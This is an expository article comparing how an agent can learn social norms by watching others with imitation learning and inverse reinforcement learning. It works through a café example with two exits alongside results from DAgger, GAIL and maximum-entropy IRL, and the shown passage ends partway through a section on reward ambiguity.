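# Learning norms by observing other agents, compared with imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning

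## What a learner can take from watching others

Norm learning by observation infers a group's rules from how its members behave while pursuing their own goals. Like two better-known methods, it lets a person or a machine learn from others instead of by trial and error alone. Imitation learning copies what others do, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for goals that would explain their behaviour. *Modeling Human Behavior* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022) describes IRL as estimating the feedback that lay behind the behaviour, and imitation learning as modelling the behaviour directly.

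All of this is social learning, which is any learning that depends on observing other individuals or the things they produce. Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, point out that much of AI relies on it without using the name. They count training a language model on human text as imitation, since the model learns to reproduce what people wrote. The people and machines a learner watches are called "observed agents", whether or not they intend to teach or know that anyone is watching. A demonstrator is an observed agent whose behaviour someone has recorded in order to teach the learner.

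### A café with two doors

Suppose a café has two exits, a near door 3 steps from the counter and a far door 7 steps away, and each step carries a penalty of 1. A delivery robot on its first day has watched 20 customers leave, 19 by the far door and one by the near door. It must now carry a parcel out quickly.

Leaving the café by the near door saves 4 steps, but almost everyone uses the far door. There are at least three possible explanations. Customers may do it out of habit, because they parked on that side or have always gone out that way. They may like the far door because it opens onto a garden. Or there may be a rule against using the near door, perhaps for the sake of a neighbour or for a reason nobody remembers. A robot carrying a parcel can use the near door without wronging anyone if the explanation is habit or liking, but would commit a violation if there is a rule.

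Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test nearly the same predicament in *NormGym*. A newcomer enters a simulated community on a grid, such as a café, that has a hidden norm, such as a ban on using a particular exit. Any agent can still walk through the forbidden exit. In every test episode, the shortest route breaks the norm, so an agent that attends only to its own task will break the norm. The researchers also made the norms arbitrary so that a language model could not simply recall the right answer from its training.

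### Situations, actions and rewards

The standard notation for problems like the newcomer's is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto (2018) introduce in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. They divide time into steps. At each step the agent is in a situation (called a "state" in the literature) and chooses an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and enters a new situation. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of each next situation s′ and reward r, given the present situation s and the action a.

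In the café, the situation is the newcomer's position on the floor and the actions are steps. The reward function is the rule that assigns the scores, and it represents what the agent wants. Here it gives −1 for every step until the newcomer is outside. Sutton and Barto describe the same scheme for a robot in a maze, where −1 per time step encourages the robot to escape as fast as it can. The agent tries to maximise its return, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards still to come. From the counter, the return is −3 by the near door and −7 by the far one. For tasks with no natural end, a discount factor below 1 shrinks later rewards and keeps the sum finite. The walk to the door doesn't need one because it ends when the newcomer gets outside.

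A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s). Taken together, the 20 customers' choices at the counter look like a policy of heading for the far door with probability 0.95 and the near door with probability 0.05. A policy doesn't include the reasons for these probabilities, so two groups of customers with quite different reasons could have the same policy.

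A trajectory is the sequence of events produced when an agent acts for a while. Sutton and Barto include rewards in the sequence: situation, action, reward, situation, action, reward, and so on. An agent learning from its own experience receives those rewards, but a watcher sees only the customers' positions and steps, so from here on a trajectory is a record of situations and actions only. Most of the difficulty comes from the missing rewards. The watcher has to infer what the customers want, or which rules they follow, from their movements and some assumption about how movements relate to wants and rules.

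"Markov" means that the next situation and reward may depend on the present situation and the chosen action but, given those two, on nothing earlier. Sutton and Barto read this as a requirement on how one describes the situation, not as a claim that the past does not matter. The description must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

The requirement is a real constraint when the learner is learning rules. Suppose a café requires customers to leave by the door they came in by. Two customers stand at the same spot by the counter, but only one of them may leave by the near door. If the situation is described only by position on the floor, no function of it can distinguish the two customers. The rule is a history-dependent norm, meaning that what it requires depends on what happened earlier. A designer who knows the rule can add the door of entry to the description,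 but an observer who does not yet know the rule has many past details to choose from, any of which might be the one to include.

### What people do, what they approve of, what they enforce

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as informal rules about what the members of a community may, must and must not do in various situations. They cover both breaking promises and how close to stand to someone in conversation. For comparing methods of learning, it helps to define a norm slightly more tightly, as a standard that a group shares and that sorts behaviour into permitted and not permitted, regardless of what each member wants.

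A behaviour can be common without being a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does whether or not they expect others to do the same. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *Diagnosing Norms* (2016) sorts collective patterns of behaviour by people's reasons for joining in. People follow a custom, such as putting up umbrellas in the rain, because it meets their needs, and they would do so whatever anyone else did. They follow a descriptive norm, such as a fashion for high heels, because they believe that others around them follow it. They follow a social norm on condition that they expect most others to follow it and also think that most others believe they ought to.

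Bicchieri notes that a custom and a descriptive norm may look identical to an observer. They differ in what people would do if circumstances changed. Suppose every other customer in the café switched to the near door tomorrow. A customer who had parked on the far side would carry on as before, while one who had been following the crowd would switch too. One who had been following a rule would first want to know whether the others still minded if it was broken. The 20 trajectories don't show how a customer would respond to such a change. To distinguish such cases, Bicchieri recommends experiments that change people's expectations and then measure what they do.

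Approval of a practice can also differ from how common it is, sometimes widely. Bicchieri reproduces survey figures on female genital cutting among women aged 15 to 49. In Sudan in 2006, 89.3 per cent had undergone it and 23.7 per cent supported it. In Burkina Faso the figures were 72.5 and 11.1 per cent, while in Chad they were close, at 44.9 and 49.4. The comparison is rough, since the first number mostly reflects decisions that families made years earlier. Bicchieri also warns that the surveys asked women about their own attitudes and not about what they thought others expected, so the reason for the gap is uncertain. One possibility is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately dislike a norm but keep conforming because each takes the others' conformity for sincere support. A learner that watched such a group would see nearly universal compliance and could easily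 mistake it for approval.

The last thing a learner can observe is enforcement. Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behaviour backed by observable sanctions, as opposed to a physical barrier or a feature of the agent's own task. A sanction is a visible response to a violation, such as a rebuke or a penalty, and it provides a different kind of evidence from the customers' routes. Sanctions can also be hard to interpret. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, observe that human groups often punish with silence, avoidance or exclusion, none of which shows the offender which rule they broke.

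Researchers disagree about where to look for a norm. Bicchieri's definition places it in people's expectations, which a watcher cannot see and a machine may not have in any recognisable form. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) instead proposes outward criteria: the group behaves in a regular way, its members maintain that regularity socially, and they could equally well have settled on another pattern. The argument for these criteria is that they apply to any type of agent, and that a search guided by human psychology would miss any norms peculiar to machines. The café example is incomplete evidence of a norm by these criteria. The customers' behaviour is regular, and they could just as well have settled on the near door, but a list of exits does not show whether anybody maintains the pattern.

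### How a norm differs from a preference

Bicchieri uses "preference" for whatever a person would choose, all things considered. In this sense, someone who loves chocolate ice cream but is allergic to it prefers vanilla, and a customer who grudgingly obeys a door rule prefers the far door. For comparing learning methods, the word is more useful if it means what an agent wants apart from the rules, which is what a reward function represents. A norm differs from a preference of this second kind in several ways that matter to a learner.

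Members of a group share a norm even if they want entirely different things. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) formalize this in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*. Each agent i has its own reward function R_i. A norm is a single function that takes any agent's history of situations and actions and returns 0 if the history complies and 1 if it violates the norm. One customer may be hurrying to a bus and another may want to smoke in the garden, but the same test applies to both. Because the function takes the whole history, it can represent rules that depend on earlier actions, such as leaving by the door one entered.

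Norms also often only prohibit actions, and Bicchieri remarks that we therefore typically do not observe the behaviour that a norm concerns. A learner has to infer a prohibition largely from the absence of an action, which can have many other explanations. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan distinguish prohibitions, such as a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory, from obligations, such as a duty to pay the cleaner within the next 30 steps. They add that the distinction is not fundamental, since either can be restated as the other by negation. Obligations can also be hard to observe. The encyclopedia entry on social norms recounts a study of the Ik, a people in Uganda, whose starving hunters went out alone so that no one could claim a share of the catch. The norm of sharing explained their behaviour even though little sharing took place.

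A norm also differs from a preference in how many policies satisfy it. A customer who prefers short walks will leave by the near door. Under a rule against using the near door, the customer can leave directly by the far door, wander round the tables first, or stay until closing time. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define tasks of this kind as a set of acceptable policies with no single best one. They prove that a reward function cannot express every such task if the reward depends only on the present step.

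One of their small examples can be set in a café. Suppose a customer may take the last pastry or the last free chair, but not both, and the situation at the chairs includes no record of whether the customer took the pastry. Three policies are acceptable (take neither, take only the pastry, take only the chair), and taking both is not. No rewards can make the three acceptable policies equally good and also better than the fourth. If taking the pastry is as good as leaving it, the two choices must have equal value, and the same goes for the chair. Taking both is then exactly as good as the other policies, so the rewards don't rule it out. A looser standard requires only that each acceptable policy beat the unacceptable one. A reward of −1 for each item taken meets that standard, with totals of 0 for taking neither, −1 for taking either one, and −2 for taking both. But an agent that maximises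 this reward will always take neither, as if it preferred to abstain, and the rule includes no such preference.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a reward function can make a set of policies jointly optimal if and only if the set can be written as a list of allowed actions for each situation, with every combination permitted. "Always go in the same direction" fails this condition, because mixing two policies that each comply can yield one that does not. The plain rule against the near door meets it, and a reward function can express that rule by scoring the forbidden step −1 and everything else 0. The difficulty therefore affects only rules that tie separate decisions together, as the pastry rule does.

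### Two questions to put to every method

The newcomer at the counter has its parcel and its 20 observations. Suppose the penalty for breaking a rule is equivalent to walking 20 steps, and let p be the probability that the rule exists. Using the near door is then equivalent, on average, to walking 3 + 20p steps, compared with 7 for the far door. The two are equal at p = 0.2, and above that the newcomer is better off using the far door.

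A learner cannot get p from the observations alone. The share of customers who used the far door, 95 per cent, is the frequency of a behaviour, and a widespread habit could produce it as readily as a rule could. To explain the frequency, a learner has to assume something about the customers, such as how well they choose, what they know about the café, or whether they want the same things as one another. Each method of learning from observation makes its own assumptions of this kind, so the first question to ask of any method is what must be true of the observed agents for the inference to work.

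The second is the learner's goal after watching. The newcomer could try to walk as the customers walk, to bring about what the customers wanted, or to deliver its own parcel as fast as it can through the doors the group allows.

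## Copying what others do: imitation learning

The newcomer could simply walk as the customers walk. The simplest form of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, treats copying as a prediction problem. An engineer cuts the recorded trajectories into pairs, each consisting of a situation and the action the demonstrator took in it. The engineer then takes a policy with adjustable parameters θ, usually a neural network, and tunes θ until the policy gives high probability to the recorded actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the loss to minimise as the negative log-likelihood of those actions. In the notation of the café, it is

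L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(a | s)],

where the average runs over the recorded pairs (s, a). A recorded action that the policy considers certain adds nothing to the loss, and one that it considers nearly impossible adds a lot.

At the counter, let q be the probability that the clone heads for the far door. Since 19 out of 20 customers went that way, the loss is −(0.95 log q + 0.05 log(1 − q)). It is lowest at q = 0.95, at about 0.20 in natural logarithms. At q = 0.999 it rises to about 0.35, because the clone then gives a probability of only 0.001 to the near door, which one customer used. The clone with the lowest loss therefore chooses each door as often as the customers did.

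Cloning needs neither a reward function nor practice in the café. It can also pass on skills that nobody knows how to write down. *Physical AI* gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Language models learn to predict text by minimising the same kind of loss.

### Why small errors compound

The loss measures errors in situations that the demonstrator reached. Once the clone starts to act, its own actions determine which situations come next, and one wrong step can take it somewhere the demonstrator never went. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage this can do. Take a task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and write J(π) for the expected total cost of policy π. If the clone departs from the demonstrator's policy π* with probability ε per step, measured on the demonstrator's own situations, then

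J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The bound grows with the square of T because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and, in the worst case, leads to mistakes at every later step. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a clone that always recovered immediately would make 0.1 mistakes per run on average. A clone that never recovered from its first mistake would average about 5, compared with the bound of 10.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports the effect in two video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, a clone of a human driver kept falling off, and recording more laps did not help. The human's laps were similar and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The clone often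 got stuck against an obstacle, a position missing from its training data.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), also trains the learner on situations that it reaches itself. The engineer trains a first clone on the demonstrator's trajectories and lets it act. The demonstrator then labels each situation the clone reached with the action the demonstrator would have taken. The engineer adds these labeled situations to the data, trains a new clone on all of it, and repeats. After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

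With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error of the best available policy on the situations the learners reached. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If mistakes are easy to undo, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

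DAgger also requires observed agents to tell the learner what they would do in situations they are not in. A customer leaving a café, for example, has no particular reason to answer such questions.

### When the square disappears

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain cloning can do better than the old bound suggests. It counts errors per trajectory instead of per step. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation, and the learner chooses from a set Π of policies that includes the demonstrator's own. After n recorded trajectories, the chance that the clone departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a new trajectory is roughly log|Π| / n, however long the trajectory is. A departure costs at most T, the length of the trajectory, so the expected extra cost is about T log|Π| / n, which is linear in T. If the total cost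 of a run has a fixed ceiling, such as a single penalty for failing to deliver the parcel, the bound does not depend on T.

The T² growth returns if the learner needs a separate rule for every step, because log|Π| then also grows with T. When the demonstrator chooses at random, the number of trajectories needed may still grow with T². The café's 20 customers, treated as one demonstrator, choose at random in this sense.

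The assumption that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy often fails. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) examines learners that see only part of what the demonstrator sees, so no policy available to them matches the demonstrator's. Their errors grew strongly with task length under cloning and less so under DAgger. The paper suggests that long tasks may be hard to clone more because of this mismatch than because of a shortage of data.

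Steering and reaching are harder still, because the actions vary continuously. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that when a smooth, deterministic clone is used, its error can exceed its error on the demonstrator's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. Their proof uses two systems that cannot be distinguished from the recordings. In each, the demonstrator makes corrections that keep that system steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not resemble the demonstrator. In their simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

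More varied demonstrations avoid compounding error, and policies can also avoid it by committing to several actions at a time, which is called action chunking. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) traces part of the benefit to predicting actions from earlier situations. A policy that acts on delayed observations reduces compounding error by the same amount.

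Human correction is still a standard remedy in robotics, though improvement can be slow. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) used 5 hours of demonstrations to train a robot to push plugs into sockets, and it succeeded in 10 per cent of trials. They then added 2 hours of corrections using HG-DAgger, a variant in which a person takes over the controls when the robot goes wrong, and success rose to 20 per cent. Their own method reached 53.3 per cent with the same amount of human work. The tests used 10 trials for each of three types of plug.

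### Matching situations as well as actions

Cloning fits each action separately and ignores where the actions lead. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, instead match the situations that the learner visits together with the actions it takes there. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure,

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π),

which is how often the policy reaches situation s and takes action a there, with later steps discounted by γ.

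Their method, known as GAIL, trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The policy acts in the environment and produces pairs of situations and actions. The classifier D learns to distinguish these pairs from the demonstrator's. The policy then receives a reward for pairs that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's, and the cycle repeats. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) writes the contest as

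min_π max_D E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_demo[log(1 − D(s, a))],

where D(s, a) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the learner. With an ideal classifier, this amounts to minimising a standard distance between the two occupancy measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the learner strays into a situation that the demonstrator never visits, the classifier can easily spot it, so the learner is under pressure to get back on course. A clone has no such pressure.

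A learner using GAIL has to act in the environment many times, and in a café with a real rule it could break that rule while practising. In later tests by other researchers, GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to learn to control a simulated hopping robot, and it did no better than chance on three Atari games.

Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from inverse reinforcement learning. They proved that inferring a reward function and then optimising it amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's. A learner that only needs the behaviour can therefore skip inferring the reward function. The classifier's score serves as a temporary reward during training, but once the policy matches the demonstrator perfectly, the score is the same for every state-action pair and contains no information about what the demonstrator wanted.

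### What the demonstrator has to be like

Both methods train the learner to behave like the demonstrator, so the learner does its own task well only if the demonstrator was good at that same task. If many of the customers leaving the café stopped to read the notice board by the door, a robot that copied them faithfully would stop there too, delaying the parcel it was supposed to deliver.

The demonstrator should also have the learner's abilities. Guo and colleagues encountered a mild mismatch. People steering a robot by remote control slow down for fine adjustments, and a learner that copies their actions becomes slow too. The researchers attributed the slowness to the remote control rather than the task, so they removed it by hand, having the robot learn the path from the human but keep its own pace. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the robot succeeded 95 per cent of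 the time with this change, compared with 77.5 per cent when it learned from the raw human actions.

Finally, the learner should see what the demonstrator sees. The Mario planner had full access to the game's internal state, while its clone worked from features of the screen image. In the café, a customer may have read a notice at the entrance that the robot never saw.

### What happens to a norm under copying

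Suppose the café does have a rule against using the near door, and the twentieth customer broke it. The clone will use the near door on 1 delivery in 20, so over 20 deliveries it has about a 64 per cent chance of breaking the rule at least once. A perfect GAIL learner would do the same, because it matches the observed behaviour, including the one use of the near door. Copying therefore reproduces the norm along with the rate at which people broke it, but the learned policy represents using the near door only as improbable, not as forbidden.

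An engineer might make the clone always take the most probable action. It would then use the far door every time, even if the customers had only been following a habit. In a café where 60 per cent of customers ignored the rule, such a clone would break it on every delivery.

The difference between a habit and a rule matters when the far door is locked. The robot should use the near door if the customers were only following a habit, but it should probably wait or ask if there is a rule. The recordings contain no locked door, so the clone's behaviour depends on how its network extrapolates. It may keep walking into the locked door, much as the Mario clone stayed pressed against its obstacle. If an engineer removes the locked door from the options and rescales the remaining probabilities, the probability of choosing the near door rises from 5 per cent to 100 per cent.

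DAgger would help here if a customer were willing to answer. "I would wait" is evidence of a rule, while "I would use the other door" is evidence against a strict one. But the clone stores either answer as one more situation-action pair. It could then produce an action for a locked door, but it would still have no rule to apply when, say, the far door is open but crowded.

### Copying the wrong cause

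A clone can also get the link between situations and actions wrong. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it brakes badly, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. A network trained with the dashboard masked out has to attend to a pedestrian in front of the car instead, and it drives well.

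More information made the learner worse, and the usual test of a predictor gives no warning of this. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a driving simulator in which one learner could see the car's recent path and another could not:

| | Recent path visible | Recent path hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
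| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The learner that saw the past predicted the demonstrator's actions better but drove worse. This is a problem for copying history-dependent norms, such as leaving by the door one came in by, because the learner needs a record of the past to follow them. That record also includes each customer's previous step, which predicts the next step very well. A clone could learn to keep moving in its current direction, and then stay standing at the counter because it isn't already moving.

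De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to treat each feature of the situation as a possible cause of the action, which gives 2^n possible sets of causes for n features. They train one network that can act on any of these sets, with the other features masked. To find the right set, they either ask the demonstrator about situations where the candidate policies disagree, or let the policies act and compare the total rewards. On two simple control tasks, tens of trial runs with rewards were enough to find the true causes. Asking the demonstrator also worked on those tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger needed, but failed on the Atari games.

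Both tests add information that the recordings lack. Without it, a learner generally cannot tell a cause from something that accompanies the action. A habit and a rule pose the same difficulty, because both predict the same 20 exits. A test can choose between the brake light and the pedestrian because both are in the picture. The café is harder in this respect, because a rule in the customers' heads is not among the recorded features. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) deals with hidden factors of this type, such as a hazard that made the driver brake but is missing from the learner's data.

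Guo and colleagues call this problem a standing hazard of imitation learning and note that each known case has needed its own fix, apart from the burdensome option of questioning the demonstrator. They encountered it when they added a small correction module to a robot model that they left unchanged. The module learns the difference between the human's action and the model's action. If it also receives the model's action as an input, it can reproduce the model's part of the difference by copying that input, and must then learn the human's entire action from a handful of corrections. On the pad-placing task, the uncorrected model succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time. Adding a module that received the model's action lowered this to 40 per cent, while adding one without that input raised it to 95 per cent.

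### Using others only as information

A learner can also watch others without trying to imitate them. In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017) placed a learner and a "teacher" in a simulated building. At the start of each episode, the goal moved to a random corner of one of the rooms. The teacher always had access to the goal's location and went straight there. It did not respond to the learner, which treated it as part of the environment. The learner was rewarded only for reaching the goal, not for following or copying the teacher.

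The learner did clearly better with the teacher present when the goal was hidden, but the teacher made no difference to its final performance when the goal was visible. In the largest training building, a lone learner sometimes failed to find the hidden goal, while one with a teacher almost always found it. The learner had learned to get close to the teacher and follow it, and this worked without further training in a new building of nine rooms. When the researchers removed the teacher, though, the learner mostly waited in its starting room for the teacher to appear. They fixed this by hiding the teacher more and more often during training.

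In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) used Goal Cycle, a game that penalises learning alone by trial and error. Agents must visit three identical-looking tiles in a hidden order that changes between episodes. An agent gains 1 point for a correct visit and loses 1.5 for a wrong one. Skilled agents share the grid, and each agent's colour shifts from red to blue as it collects rewards, so a newcomer can see who is doing well.

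Ordinary reinforcement learning failed even with skilled agents in view. The learners visited one tile, which always earns a reward, and then stopped. An agent gets no reward for watching another succeed, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Ndousse and colleagues therefore gave the learner a second task, predicting what it would see next, which requires some ability to anticipate the other agents. Some runs still failed completely, but most ended up scoring higher than the skilled agents. The successful learners waited while a skilled agent tried the tiles and took the penalties for its mistakes, and followed only once the order was clear. When the researchers removed the penalty for wrong visits, the learners never learned to rely on others.

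They also moved the trained agents to a version with four tiles, a building with four rooms, and a maze, each with new skilled agents. In all three, imitation learners did worse than the agents they had copied, although they had trained on those agents' exact situations and actions. The social learners did better because they had learned to take cues from whichever agents were present. However, the social learners could also become dependent on having other agents around. Adding training episodes in which they were alone solved this, and the resulting agents outperformed agents that had only trained alone.

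Both designs assume that the learner and the observed agents have the same goal. Borsa and colleagues' teacher moves toward the learner's goal, and in Goal Cycle every agent has the same reward function, although each collects its own points. Both teams largely left differing goals to future work, though Borsa and colleagues ran a preliminary test with conflicting goals.

In the café the goals differ, and the newcomer is rewarded only for speed. A robot that can already see both exits is like Borsa and colleagues' learner when the goal is in view. It learns nothing useful from watching the customers and will use the near door every time. A robot that cannot see the exits might follow a customer out by the far door, and so keep the rule by accident until it discovers the shorter way. For either robot, the rule matters only if breaking it brings a penalty in the robot's own reward, as a wrong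 tile does in Goal Cycle.

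## Working out what others want: inverse reinforcement learning

The newcomer could also ask what the customers wanted when they walked to the far door. Russell (1998) posed the general problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) restate it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising. The learner has measurements of the agent's behaviour in various circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. In the café, these are the record of exits, what a customer can see from the counter, and the floor plan.

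A reward function is useful because it still applies when the surroundings change. If someone moves the counter, a clone has learned only the old steps, but a robot that has learned what the customers wanted can plan a new route.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives their condition for an agent that always takes action a₁. For every other action a,

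(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each situation, P_a is the table of probabilities of the next situation after action a, and γ is the discount factor. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each situation if it follows its policy. The condition therefore requires that switching once to another action never increases this expected reward. It is linear in R, so a computer can search the possible rewards efficiently.

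However, a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition. Someone who wants nothing has no reason to prefer either door, so any route is optimal. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy a key issue. They suggest choosing a reward that makes the observed action better than the next best one by as much as possible, while keeping the rewards small. These are preferences about what a reward function should look like, and the behaviour provides no evidence for them.

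The assumption that people always choose optimally also fits the café badly. Let w be how much more a customer values leaving by the far door, measured in steps. The far door is optimal if w is at least 4, and the near door is optimal if w is at most 4. If all the customers want the same thing, both choices can be optimal only when w is exactly 4, and then the assumption doesn't explain why 19 of 20 made the same choice.

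### Matching the totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed at a policy as good as the demonstrator's, whether or not the learner finds the true reward. Their method starts from a list of features φ(s), which are measurable facts about a situation, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·φ(s). Features in the café might be "took a step", "left by the far door" and "left by the near door". The expected total of each feature under a policy π is

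μ(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t)],

and the value of the policy is θ·μ(π). Two policies with the same totals are therefore equally good whatever the weights are.

Without discounting, the customers average 6.8 steps, 0.95 far-door exits and 0.05 near-door exits each. The learner looks for the weights under which the customers outscore every policy it has tried so far by the widest margin. It then works out the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list of policies tried, and repeats until the margin is small. Abbeel and Ng proved that this takes few rounds and that the resulting policy performs about as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own unknown reward.

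The guarantee covers only the features on the list. If "left by the near door" is one of them, the learner breaks a door rule about as often as a clone would. If the designer listed only steps, matching the totals does not ensure that the learner follows the rule.

### Customers who usually choose well

Many different mixtures of policies produce the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle the choice by taking the most spread-out distribution over whole paths that still matches the totals, so that the model adds no preference the data do not require. If actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a path ζ is

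P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where f_ζ contains the feature totals along the path and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A path worth one unit more is about 2.7 times as likely. Agents that choose this way are called noisily rational: they make mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

The learner then finds the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. The slope of the log-likelihood is the observed feature totals minus the totals the model expects:

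∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ | θ) f_ζ.

If the customers use the far door more often than the model predicts, the door's weight goes up. At the best weights, the predicted and observed totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. Their model of the road network had over 300,000 segments and used 22 features, such as the type of road and the number of left turns. For new trips with a known start and end, the model's most likely route shared an average of 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4 per cent for the fastest route. The drivers were not trying to teach anyone, so the method can work on ordinary behaviour, although in this test the researchers knew each destination and the main things a driver might care about.

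In the café, suppose that each step costs 1 unit and treat the exit as a single choice. The near door is worth −3 and the far door −7 + w. The ratio of their probabilities is exp(w − 4), which has to equal 19, so

w = 4 + ln 19 ≈ 6.9.

The 4 is the extra walking that the customers accepted, and the other 2.9 reflects how rarely anyone chose differently. A robot that adopts this reward will use the far door as long as the detour is shorter than about 7 steps. If someone moves the counter so that the far door is 8 steps further than the near one, the robot will leave by the near door, whereas someone who had learned a rule against using the near door would still walk to the far one.

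The estimate also depends heavily on the one customer who used the near door. If the penalty for breaking a rule were equivalent to walking 20 steps, noisily rational customers would break it about once in 9 million exits. One violation among 20 customers lowers the inferred penalty to 6.9 steps. If all 20 had complied, no finite penalty would fit best, because a higher one would always fit slightly better. The learned reward would then depend on whatever limit the designer had set.

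It also matters whether the noise applies to whole paths or to the choice at each junction. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. Their model applies the noise to whole paths and gives each route a probability of one third. A model that applies it at each junction gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. For the café, suppose there are 19 equally short ways round the tables to the far door and only one to the near door. If longer routes are ignored, the whole-path model predicts 19 far-door exits in 20 when w is only 4. The extra 2.9 units would then come from the arrangement of the tables.

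### Keeping several explanations open

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian version gives a probability to every candidate reward function instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior P(R), which states how plausible each reward function is before any observation. The probability of an action is

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q*(s, a; R)) / Z,

where Q* is the total reward the agent would collect by taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. The number α represents how reliably the agent picks good actions. After a set of observed actions, the probability of R is proportional to

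exp(α Σ_i Q*(s_i, a_i; R)) P(R).

With α = 1 in the café, the 20 exits are about a third as likely if w is 9 as they are if w is 6.9, the best estimate. They are about 27 times less likely if w is 5 than if it is 6.9. Twenty customers are therefore consistent with a wide range of values of w. Changing α shifts the whole range. The best estimate is 5.5 if α is 2 and 9.9 if α is one half.

The learner can act on these probabilities by following the policy that is optimal for the average reward function, which a theorem in the same paper shows has the smallest expected loss. A robot that assigns a 50% probability to a rule with a penalty of 20 should act as if a penalty of 10 were certain. This is the same calculation as the newcomer's 3 + 20p, and it treats a possible prohibition as a penalty that a large enough saving can outweigh.

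Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the agent's policy does not depend on earlier actions and observations. A norm that depends on history breaks this assumption if the record contains only positions.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

A w of 6.9 could mean that customers like the far door or that they dislike the near one. The two explanations predict the same behaviour with two doors, but different behaviour if the café opens a third door 5 steps from the counter. A robot that learned a liking for the far door will still go there, since that door is worth −7 + 6.9 = −0.1 and the new one is worth −5. A robot that learned a dislike of the near door will use the new door, because it is 5 steps away and the far door is 7.

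The ambiguity is much wider when behaviour extends over many steps. In maximum causal entropy IRL, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the most popular formulation, one can take any function v of the situation and build the reward

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

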